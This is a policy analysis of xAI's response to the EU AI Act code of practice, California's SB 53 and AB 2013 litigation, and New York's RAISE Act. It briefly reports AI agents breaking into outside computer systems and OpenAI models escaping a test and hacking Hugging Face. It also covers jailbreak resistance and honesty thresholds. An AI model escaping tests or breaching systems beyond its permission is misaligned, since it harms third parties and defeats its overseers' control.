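SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is the best public evidence on the duties under Article 55. With its safeguards off, the model scored 80.4 percent on a test of exploiting known software flaws, compared with 73.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With safeguards on, it refused 97.9 percent of dangerous requests about biology. When testers used jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards), it complied with only 0.73 percent of forbidden requests. xAI calls the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry "sub-threshold", but the card does not give the threshold,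 so readers can't check how close the model came to it.

The July card has no section on loss of control or harmful manipulation, two of the four risks that every signatory has to examine. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) had covered both in April, under the company's own published safety framework. The July card does include tests of honesty and of a tendency to agree with users' mistakes, which xAI regards as relevant to controlling the model. It names outside firms that ran capability tests but no outside evaluator of safety. The full model report goes to the AI Office and not to the public, so these gaps don't prove that xAI broke its commitments, but they leave outsiders with little reason for confidence beyond xAI's word.

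### Do the copyright provisions overreach?

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (2025) contains one commitment, to have a copyright policy, with five measures under it. The first requires signatories to put the policy in a single document and make particular people responsible for it. Article 53 already requires a policy, so this measure adds only those organizational requirements.

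Two measures concern crawling. According to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published*, the first commits signatories not to bypass technical barriers such as paywalls, and to exclude websites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognized as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. The second commits them to obey robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs. The Act already requires providers to respect opt-outs, though it doesn't name robots.txt. The last two measures, which go further beyond the Act's wording, commit signatories to take reasonable steps to keep their models from producing infringing copies and to provide a contact for complaints from copyright owners.

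xAI therefore has a point, if "over-reach" means that the chapter contains steps that the Act doesn't spell out. But that is what a code of practice is for, and no company has to sign it. An objection to the Act itself would be stronger. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, says that providers should follow the copyright rule wherever they train their models. xAI trains in Tennessee. It might be free under American law to use a web page whose owner has opted out, yet have to leave that page out in order to sell the model in Europe. A company could reasonably call this an attempt to apply European copyright law abroad. xAI didn't make that argument in its statement, however, and refusing the chapter doesn't remove the problem.

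Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, gave the objection some independent support by calling the code's third draft "unnecessarily restrictive on copyright". It thought the rules against using pirated content and reproducing protected works made sense, but its main concern was the duty to respect opt-outs, which again comes from EU law as well as the code.

The Commission has replied that the code is voluntary and that xAI may show compliance in another way. It has also treated respecting opt-outs as a legal duty for all developers. In December 2025 it consulted on which opt-out protocols developers should recognize, and SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reported that the consultation served the Act's own duty as well as the code. Maynard notes that 38 organizations of creators and rightsholders had the opposite complaint, that the EU's rules did not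 give them enough information to exercise their rights. The AI Office will check whether a provider has filled in the training-data summary correctly, but not whether it used a particular work. Owners still have to prove that themselves in a national court, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*.

xAI's own conduct weakens its objection further. In July 2026 it wrote only that it respected opt-out signals, and gave the example of X users who had opted out of training. The update, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), extended this to web pages whose owners had said that crawlers should not collect them for AI training. xAI added that it used a US government list of piracy markets to help it exclude sites that persistently infringe copyright. It described those sites in almost the same words as the chapter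 it had refused.

xAI's practices only partly match the code. The company uses an American list, and only "as a signal", while the code relies on European courts and authorities. xAI doesn't mention robots.txt by name, and it gives no details of a complaints procedure or of safeguards against infringing outputs. Still, if xAI can follow something close to the two crawling measures while training frontier models, those measures can't be very harmful to innovation. xAI may object more to promising a regulator that it will continue these practices than to the practices themselves.

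### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

xAI was slow to meet the summary duty. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* criticized it, along with OpenAI and Google, for publishing no summary although the duty was already in force. Its first one appeared in July 2026, less than a month before the AI Office could begin to punish violations. Refusing the code doesn't explain the delay. OpenAI and Google had signed every chapter and were late too.

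The AI Office's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. That year's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but not these powers. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now demand documents, test models itself and restrict access to the EU market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

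The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. Mätzler wrote that the office expected companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If that is right, the office still judges providers against the chapters that xAI refused to sign. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

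Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the copyright questions went to companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. xAI had published its summary by then, so it would have received the copyright questions only if it had not answered the informal ones. Virkkunen did not name any recipients.

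The Commission's tone hardened in September, after several incidents in which AI agents from other developers broke into outside computer systems. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In November the Commission sent further questions about safety incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both companies had signed the whole code, so signing it evidently doesn't prevent scrutiny after such incidents.

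By early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly announced any request, model evaluation or fine aimed at xAI under these rules, though it may have contacted the company privately. The closest thing to an adverse finding came from outside the AI Office. In October 2025 a Dutch privacy investigation examined the election advice that chatbots gave. The Commission received the results, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows*, reported that they appeared to show early violations of the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's better-known investigation of Grok, over sexualized images made with it, is a separate case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*).

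## What has xAI said about SB 53 and the RAISE Act?

Neither xAI nor Musk appears to have said publicly whether they support or oppose California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. xAI came closest in a safety framework it updated two days before SB 53 took effect, where it stated in one sentence that the framework complies with the law. The silence is a little odd because both laws cover much the same subject matter as the EU safety chapter that xAI had agreed to sign.

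### What the laws require

Both laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or have begun to. Most duties fall only on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or escaping control.

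| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A large developer publishes how it approaches catastrophic risks, and must follow what it publishes | The same, but it must describe "in detail" how it handles them |
| Report on each new model | Basic facts from every frontier developer; risk assessments and results from large ones | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
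| Maximum fine for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model from theft. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written just before the final votes, calls this "a very light-touch approach" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

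The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement listing its main owners and every name under which it does business. The developer must file again when the model changes hands or the information changes materially. If the law had been in force in 2026, SpaceX's purchase of xAI and the two name changes would probably each have required a new filing.

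Neither law contains SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, or its shutdown requirement. SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. By comparison, a first violation of SB 1047 could have cost xAI about $16 million. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the changes to SB 53 followed lobbying by the technology industry.

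New York's legislature had passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act, with whistleblower protections and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offenses. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and signed it in December 2025 only after lawmakers had agreed to changes. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they brought the act into line with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text has lower fines and no whistleblower section.

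Illinois then restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as similar to the other two laws, except that large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The whistleblower rules start on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the framework and audit duties don't start until 2028.

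### Does xAI meet the $500 million test?

xAI almost certainly meets the $500 million revenue threshold, because its affiliates' revenue counts. The RAISE Act defines an affiliate as a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. X Corp. is xAI's subsidiary, and Musk already controlled both companies before they merged. Twitter reported revenue of about $5 billion for 2021, its last full year as a public company, so X would have exceeded the threshold in 2025 even if it had lost four-fifths of that. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has revenue far above $500 million. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that even major investors could count as affiliates in California.

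If affiliates' revenue didn't count, whether the heavier duties applied would depend on sales of Grok alone, and a young developer might stay below the revenue threshold for a year or two. During that time it would only have to report incidents to the state and disclose a short list of facts about each model. The affiliate rule stops a rich owner from avoiding the heavier duties by keeping its AI work in a separate company with little revenue.

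The compute test is a closer call for any single model. The estimate for Grok 4.5 is just below 10^26 operations, but it leaves out the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that New York also counts. A company needs only one model above the threshold to be a frontier developer, and the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* named xAI as one of the few companies that had already crossed the threshold when Newsom signed SB 53. xAI has also acted as if the law covers it by publishing a framework, which only large developers have to do.

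### What the Future of Life Institute found

The Future of Life Institute, which Musk has helped to fund, regularly grades AI developers on safety. In November 2025 it recorded "No public stance" for xAI on SB 53, the RAISE Act and federal preemption of state AI laws. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, repeated those entries and also recorded no stance on SB 315. Neither Musk nor xAI appears to have taken a stance since.

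For the 2026 edition, the institute's staff searched company documents, interviews with executives, testimony and news reports up to June 3. They also sent a survey to all nine companies in the index, and five replied. xAI did not, although it had answered the previous survey. The survey asked about whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety practices, so the findings on legislation must have come mostly from the staff's own searches.

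Those searches were not perfect. The institute also lists xAI as having no public stance on the EU AI Act, although xAI had criticized the Act when it announced that it would sign the safety chapter. The November entries on the RAISE Act and preemption were carried over from an edition published that summer, and the institute may not have rechecked them. Its finding on SB 53 deserves more trust because it was new in November, and because the institute had registered its own support for the bill and so had good reason to notice if Musk did the same.

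### How other developers and trade groups responded

Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the registered supporters and opponents in the Assembly committee's analysis. It told lawmakers that it would prefer federal rules but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Anthropic said that it and several rivals already did most of what SB 53 required. It therefore gave up little by endorsing the bill, and the law would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by doing less.

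On August 11, 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* objected that companies could then follow looser rules and ignore California's. The EU code, for example, requires developers to have a safety framework but not to publish it in full. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, called OpenAI's appeal to harmony "very disingenuous" because the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation.

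xAI could have benefited from Lehane's proposal. It had announced only eleven days earlier that it would sign the EU safety chapter, which overlaps with SB 53 far more than the two chapters it refused. Whether one chapter would have been enough is unclear, and xAI does not seem to have joined the request.

OpenAI has since changed its position. It endorsed the Illinois bill, and in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) noted that OpenAI had once opposed the law.

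Neither xAI nor X Corp. is on the committee's lists, but OpenAI, Google and Meta are missing too. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, all trade groups, said they would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it. They argued that it ignored small developers with dangerous models, put trade secrets at risk and could cost a company $1 million for a paperwork error. The Future of Life Institute connects Google and Meta to groups that fought the frontier safety laws, but it names no such group for xAI. That is weak evidence that xAI was not opposing the bill through others, and it would be weaker still if xAI belonged to a trade group, perhaps through X Corp. The committee's lists also don't cover private conversations, and Transformer heard that companies were making their complaints mostly in Senator Scott Wiener's office rather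 than in public.

### xAI's safety framework

xAI already had a framework before it needed one. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated August 20, 2025, several weeks before the Legislature passed SB 53. The company updated it on December 30 as xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), with the sentence about complying with California's law.

The December version set two numerical thresholds for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test that xAI built with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers when pressured to lie.

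Both limits are loose. If each dangerous question had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 14 times would have about an even chance of success:

1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51

In practice, attempts are not independent, and a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again. The honesty threshold is harder to defend, because a model that lied in 49 percent of the test cases would pass.

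The thresholds also measure the wrong thing for SB 53, which requires a developer to describe how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities. xAI's thresholds measure how often a model refuses or lies, not what it could do if its safeguards failed. The framework set no numerical threshold for hacking and relied on the model's ordinary refusals, because outside tests had found xAI's models less capable than human professionals. Anthropic's SB 53 framework, by contrast, describes a tiered system for evaluating capabilities. xAI's approach may still be lawful, because SB 53 specifies little about what a framework must contain.

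The Future of Life Institute's outside reviewers gave xAI a D for its safety framework and an F overall. They criticized xAI for not testing whether its models could do AI research, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also said that no procedure linked a breached threshold to a decision about release. That is slightly unfair, because the December framework described both thresholds as criteria for deployment. But the framework also let xAI release a model if the expected benefits outweighed the risks shown by a test, so the company could easily override the thresholds. xAI does not appear to have answered the criticism.

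xAI did publish a new *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective June 30, 2026, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence. The framework makes an acceptable level of risk a condition of release and adds harmful manipulation to the main risks, but it drops the numerical thresholds and refers to risk tiers without defining them. It uses the vocabulary of the EU code and never names SB 53. The document offers little explanation for the change beyond a remark that xAI may revise its approach as it gains experience.

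California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a vague framework is legally safer than a precise one. Outsiders cannot tell whether that is why xAI dropped the numbers, but other developers have the same incentive. This incentive is a weakness of laws that let companies write their own standards.

### What the silence probably means

A small policy staff is a poor explanation for xAI's silence of more than a year on SB 53, though it could explain why the company skipped the institute's survey. Musk endorsed SB 1047 with a single post, and xAI issued a public statement on the EU code. Outside lawyers can run a lawsuit, but someone at xAI still has to decide which laws to challenge.

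xAI's choice of targets is more informative. On December 29, 2025, it sued California over AB 2013, the training-data law, and the next day it updated its framework to comply with SB 53. It was plainly willing to fight the state that week, and it left SB 53 alone. A victory over AB 2013 could weaken SB 53 as well, so xAI had less need to challenge both. Even so, a company that found SB 53 intolerable would probably have said something by now.

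xAI most likely accepts these laws because the maximum fines are small for a company of its size and it needs much of the same paperwork for the EU. This acceptance doesn't amount to support, since compliance is compulsory and a company that cared about making the laws work would probably not have replaced numerical thresholds with undefined tiers.

Musk also had little to gain by commenting. Praising a California Democrat's law would have set him against the Trump administration, which wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Attacking it would have been awkward because he had backed a much stricter bill a year earlier.

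## Why is xAI fighting California's training data law?

xAI argues that California's AB 2013 would force it to give competitors valuable secrets about how it trains Grok. On a narrow reading the law requires nothing of the kind, and xAI published a short disclosure the day after it sued. The real dispute is over how much more the state could demand. xAI's lawyers have also framed the case so broadly that a complete victory would make many other disclosure laws harder to defend.

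### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013 applies to any person or company that builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California. Before each release, the developer must describe the system's training data on its website, even if the system is free. Retraining or fine-tuning a model requires a new posting if it materially changes what the model does or how well it performs. The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022, including every version of Grok. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law has no exemption for small companies and no general exemption for models that anyone can download.

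The posting must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers at least twelve items. The table lists these items, from Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, beside the trade secret claims in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

| Item | What the developer must state | Does xAI claim a trade secret? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sources or owners of the datasets | Yes |
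| 2 | How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | Yes |
| 3 | The number of data points, in general ranges if it prefers | Yes |
| 4 | The types of data points | Yes |
| 5 | Whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent | Only if "yes" or "no" is not enough |
| 6 | Whether it bought or licensed the datasets | Yes |
| 7 | Whether they include personal information | Only if "yes" or "no" is not enough |
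| 8 | Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Only if "yes" or "no" is not enough |
| 9 | Whether it cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose | Only if "yes" or "no" is not enough |
| 10 | When it collected the data, and whether it is still collecting | No |
| 11 | When it first used the datasets | No |
| 12 | Whether it used synthetic data, which a computer generates | Only if "yes" or "no" is not enough |

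Half of the items begin with "whether", so a developer could arguably answer most of those in one word. But the law doesn't define "high-level summary", and the twelve items are only a minimum, so a developer can't be sure that short answers are enough.

The law exempts three kinds of system: those that serve only to protect security and integrity, those that only operate aircraft in US airspace, and those developed for national security or defense and available only to a federal body. The public versions of Grok don't fall into any of these categories.

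AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. The attorney general would probably enforce it by suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. According to Popular AI, the state's justice department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure rule.

### What xAI and OpenAI published

xAI posted its disclosure on December 30, 2025, in the same document as the safety framework that it updated for SB 53. In a footnote to its motion, xAI called the disclosure a precaution that reveals no trade secrets, but it saw "a material risk that California will find xAI's disclosure insufficient".

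OpenAI complied without suing, and its description of its data sources is much like xAI's. xAI lists broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. OpenAI lists public material, data from partnerships, and information from users and human trainers. These categories are too broad for an illustrator to tell whether either company trained on a particular drawing. OpenAI also states that it began collecting data around 2018 and that it uses synthetic data. It describes the data for its systems as a group instead of model by model.

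Anthropic also posted a disclosure. Sokhansanj found both companies' disclosures general, especially OpenAI's. If California accepts OpenAI's categories as sufficient, xAI will have to explain why disclosing similar categories would expose its own secrets.

xAI's European disclosure makes that harder. The summary that EU law made it publish for Grok 4.5 in July 2026 already covers, in broad terms, much of what California asks about sources, size, data types, licensing and synthetic data. xAI can still argue that the US Constitution stops an American state from making the same demand. But it can hardly call information at that level of detail secret any longer, at least for Grok 4.5.

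### The trade secret claim

In its complaint of December 29, 2025, xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It asked the court to declare the law unconstitutional and permanently bar California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, from enforcing it, Goodwin (2026) reported. The motion that followed in January 2026 sets out the argument in detail. It begins with the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use:

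1. Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner tries to keep it secret.
2. xAI's data sources, the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them meet that definition.
3. Trade secrets are property.
4. Forced publication destroys a secret, and so takes the property.
5. California offers no payment, so it can't enforce the law against xAI.

The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data. xAI also has evidence that it guards its information. Its employees sign confidentiality agreements and get access only to the datasets they need, for a limited time.

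xAI's case is weakest on whether a high-level summary would reveal anything valuable. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reported that xAI argued in the complaint that if OpenAI learned of an important dataset that only xAI was using, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it. That is plausible for a named dataset, but much less so for a phrase like "public internet data". The law also asks only whether a developer cleaned its data and why, not how. California replies that it wants general descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

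xAI offers two accounts of how the taking happens. In the bolder one, the right to keep others out is the whole value of a secret, so forced publication is always a taking, whatever the state's reasons. The other uses a balancing test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which courts weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. A footnote reserves xAI's right to ask the Supreme Court to overrule *Penn Central*. Lawyers often preserve arguments this way, but it suggests that xAI's were already thinking well beyond the trial court.

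The argument from expectations is stronger for older models. xAI began developing models in early 2023, before the bill appeared in January 2024. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court found no taking of data that the company submitted after the law made clear the government might disclose it. On that reasoning, xAI has a better claim for Grok-1 and Grok-2, which it released before Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, than for Grok-3 and Grok-4, released in 2025.

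xAI also cites *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients. This may be its most useful precedent, because it concerned a disclosure law with a consumer purpose. But Massachusetts had demanded a list of additives for every brand, in order of quantity, which is a good deal closer to a recipe than a high-level summary is.

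### The compelled speech and vagueness claims

The protection against compelled speech covers even plain facts. xAI argues that AB 2013 regulates speech by its content, and so must pass strict scrutiny, because it makes developers address particular subjects. xAI also accuses California of favoring some viewpoints, because the exemptions let developers of security, aviation and defense systems keep their data private. Citing a legislative analysis that mentioned identifying and reducing bias, xAI infers that California wants to influence Grok's answers through pressure over its training data.

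Sokhansanj considers the argument about the exemptions weak, since an exemption based on a system's purpose doesn't obviously favor one opinion over another. The argument about bias has some support in the legislative record, but AB 2013 doesn't require a developer to report on bias or do anything about it.

xAI argues that the law would fail a milder test as well. Consumers care how well a model performs, it reasons, and the test results in its model cards tell them more about that than a description of the training data. Only competitors have the expertise to use such a description. California answers that the summaries help people choose between models and judge where a model's biases or limitations might come from. The state called this "classic commercial speech" in its appeal brief, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported.

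xAI has too narrow an idea of who the consumers are. In its brief against xAI, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) mentions parents who want to know whether a chatbot learned from images of child abuse, and companies in regulated industries that could be liable for the AI products they buy. Neither group needs to be able to build a model to find the information useful.

xAI argues that AB 2013 is too vague to satisfy due process, which requires a law to give fair notice of what it demands. It objects that the law defines neither "dataset" nor "data point", and that nobody can tell whether a summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". One passage refers to data used to train a system and another to data used in its development, which could be a much larger collection. These complaints are reasonable, especially as the attorney general had issued no guidance when xAI sued.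 California says it wants only high-level descriptions, which partly answers the complaints but still doesn't tell a developer how much detail is enough.

Both sides have trouble keeping their arguments consistent. xAI claims the law is too unclear to follow, but also that it appears to demand trade secrets. California needs the summaries to be too general to expose a secret but detailed enough to help a buyer. The state's position is easier to defend, because a buyer may care about broad facts that would reveal very little to a rival, such as whether a model was trained on users' conversations.

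### Why Judge Bernal refused to suspend the law

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court for central California denied xAI a preliminary injunction. Before considering the constitutional questions, he ruled that xAI could sue, the only point the company won. California had argued that xAI could not sue, but it declined to rule out enforcement against the company, which made the threat credible, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). California might have ended much of the dispute by declaring xAI's disclosure adequate. After the hearing, xAI complained that the state still had not properly informed the court about any plans for enforcement, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta*.

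Bernal found the trade secret claim too general, because a company has to describe a secret precisely enough to distinguish it from common knowledge in its field. xAI had conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and it had not alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. The January motion has the same weakness, since its example of why sources matter is a hypothetical developer of legal AI that gets data from Justia, a legal website, as well as from the courts' own sites.

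Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that the judge criticized these "generalizations and hypotheticals", though he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. xAI would not have to publish its secrets to prove that they exist, because courts can seal evidence. In its own motion, xAI cites an order protecting training data in a lawsuit against OpenAI. xAI can still repair this claim if it has the facts to support it.

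The free speech claim came closer to success. AB 2013 requires companies to communicate directly with the public, and Bernal read Ninth Circuit precedent as generally requiring strict scrutiny of such a law unless the speech is commercial. Courts usually define commercial speech as speech that only proposes a transaction, as an advertisement does, and a summary of training data is not an advertisement.

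Bernal relied on *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit took a broader view of commercial speech. The case concerned an Oregon law requiring drug companies to report pricing information. The appeals court treated the reports as commercial speech because they gave buyers facts about products and expressed no separate message. Bernal thought AB 2013 probably works the same way, by helping people compare AI models. He also rejected xAI's theory about bias. The phrase xAI had quoted, about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", came from the California Labor Federation, a union group, not from a legislator or the law itself.

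He then applied the intermediate scrutiny test from *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. Bernal wrote that it strained credulity to say no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from its training data. But he had too little evidence on whether the law requires more disclosure than necessary. For example, California might be able to inform consumers with fewer questions or by exempting old models that hardly anyone uses. This lack of evidence probably explains why he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win. He refused a preliminary injunction because xAI had to show that it was likely to win. *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026), from Jones Walker, stressed that he did not rule that AB 2013 is constitutional.

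On vagueness, the judge noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty, and that an open-ended list can still give fair warning. He left for later the harder question of whether a developer must describe the data behind another company's system that it has licensed or built into its own. xAI had not alleged that it offered such a system.

### The precedent that X set

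xAI relies heavily on a case that another of Musk's companies won. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against part of AB 587, which required social media companies to report to California on how they moderated content. Companies had to explain whether and how they dealt with categories that the state had chosen, such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found that this would force them to reveal their opinions on heated political questions, and it applied strict scrutiny.

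However, the ruling left room for other disclosure laws. The court accepted that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies might be commercial speech, because a company that publishes them is stating facts about its service. Bernal distinguished AB 2013 on similar grounds, since the size of a dataset, or whether a developer licensed it, is a fact about a product and doesn't commit anyone to a political view.

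xAI's best reply concerns the two items that ask for a purpose, one for the datasets and one for any cleaning. Suppose xAI removed some material because it considered it politically slanted. Explaining that choice could reveal an opinion, and the example isn't far-fetched, because Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to chatbots that he considers politically biased. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that there is nothing controversial about why developers clean data, which is true of removing duplicates but not of every filter. Even so, xAI's point would justify blocking two of the twelve items at most.

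### The appeal

xAI took the case to the Ninth Circuit as No. 26-1591. In its opening brief it called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as reported by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Much of the brief disputes that the summaries are commercial speech. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology went through its main arguments and answered each one:

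| xAI's argument | The reply |
|---|---|
| Commercial speech only proposes a transaction | The Supreme Court wrote that this is how courts "usually" define it |
| The Oregon drug companies reported to an agency, but AB 2013 requires publication | The agency in Oregon published the reports, apart from trade secrets |
| xAI has no economic motive to publish the summaries | Tobacco companies have no economic motive to print health warnings |

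The second argument is xAI's best, because Bernal himself found that a duty to address the public directly calls for stricter review than a duty to report to the government. The third, if accepted, would make nearly every product warning suspect.

If the summaries are commercial speech, the appeals court still has to choose a test. California and its supporters want it to use the test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which is more lenient than the one Bernal used. In that case, Ohio had disciplined a lawyer for advertising that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in such an advertisement if the rule is reasonably related to the state's interest and isn't unduly burdensome.

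xAI would confine *Zauderer* to misleading advertising. The Ninth Circuit rejected that limit in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), a case about notices on cell phone radiation. A panel of the same court will find it hard to decide otherwise, but the Supreme Court could. Sokhansanj thinks that xAI's arguments seem aimed at higher courts, where the law is less settled.

On July 22, 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against the government, filed a brief recommending that courts review laws less strictly when they give people accurate information about commercial products. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes companies' control over information about AI systems as a monopoly that transparency laws can disrupt. In September, xAI replied that even a partial account of its data sources could show rivals what to collect.

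The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. The question is difficult for the state because consumers could always want one more fact, so their interest alone sets no limit. *Zauderer* excludes controversial statements and undue burdens, but it doesn't specify how much factual detail is too much. By November 28 the court had not published a decision. Bernal has paused the case in his own court until it does, and AB 2013 remains in force.

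The Ninth Circuit's ruling of November 9, 2026, on two California climate laws hints at how it might rule on AB 2013. The court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. At the argument in January, the judges had focused on whether the laws compelled speech and whether that speech was commercial, Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Oral Argument Highlights* (2026) reported. The court was evidently willing to split up a disclosure regime, so it could likewise uphold most of AB 2013 and suspend the items about purpose.

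### Does the case threaten every AI transparency law?

Transformer reported fears that a broad ruling for xAI could put nearly any disclosure law at risk, whether or not it concerns AI. That depends on the reason the court gives:

| If the Ninth Circuit decides that | AB 2013 | SB 53 and similar laws |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* applies | Would probably survive | Safer where they require plain facts about a model |
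| Intermediate scrutiny applies | Would depend on evidence about narrower alternatives | Easier to challenge and delay |
| Strict scrutiny applies | Would probably fall | Public safety frameworks and model reports at serious risk |
| The law takes trade secrets | Could not force xAI to publish them without payment | Little affected |
| The law is too vague | Legislators could rewrite it | Little affected |

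A ruling on trade secrets would be hard to extend to SB 53, because that law lets developers redact trade secrets and AB 2013 has no such provision. California could probably remove much of xAI's case by adding a similar provision to AB 2013, though companies might then redact almost everything.

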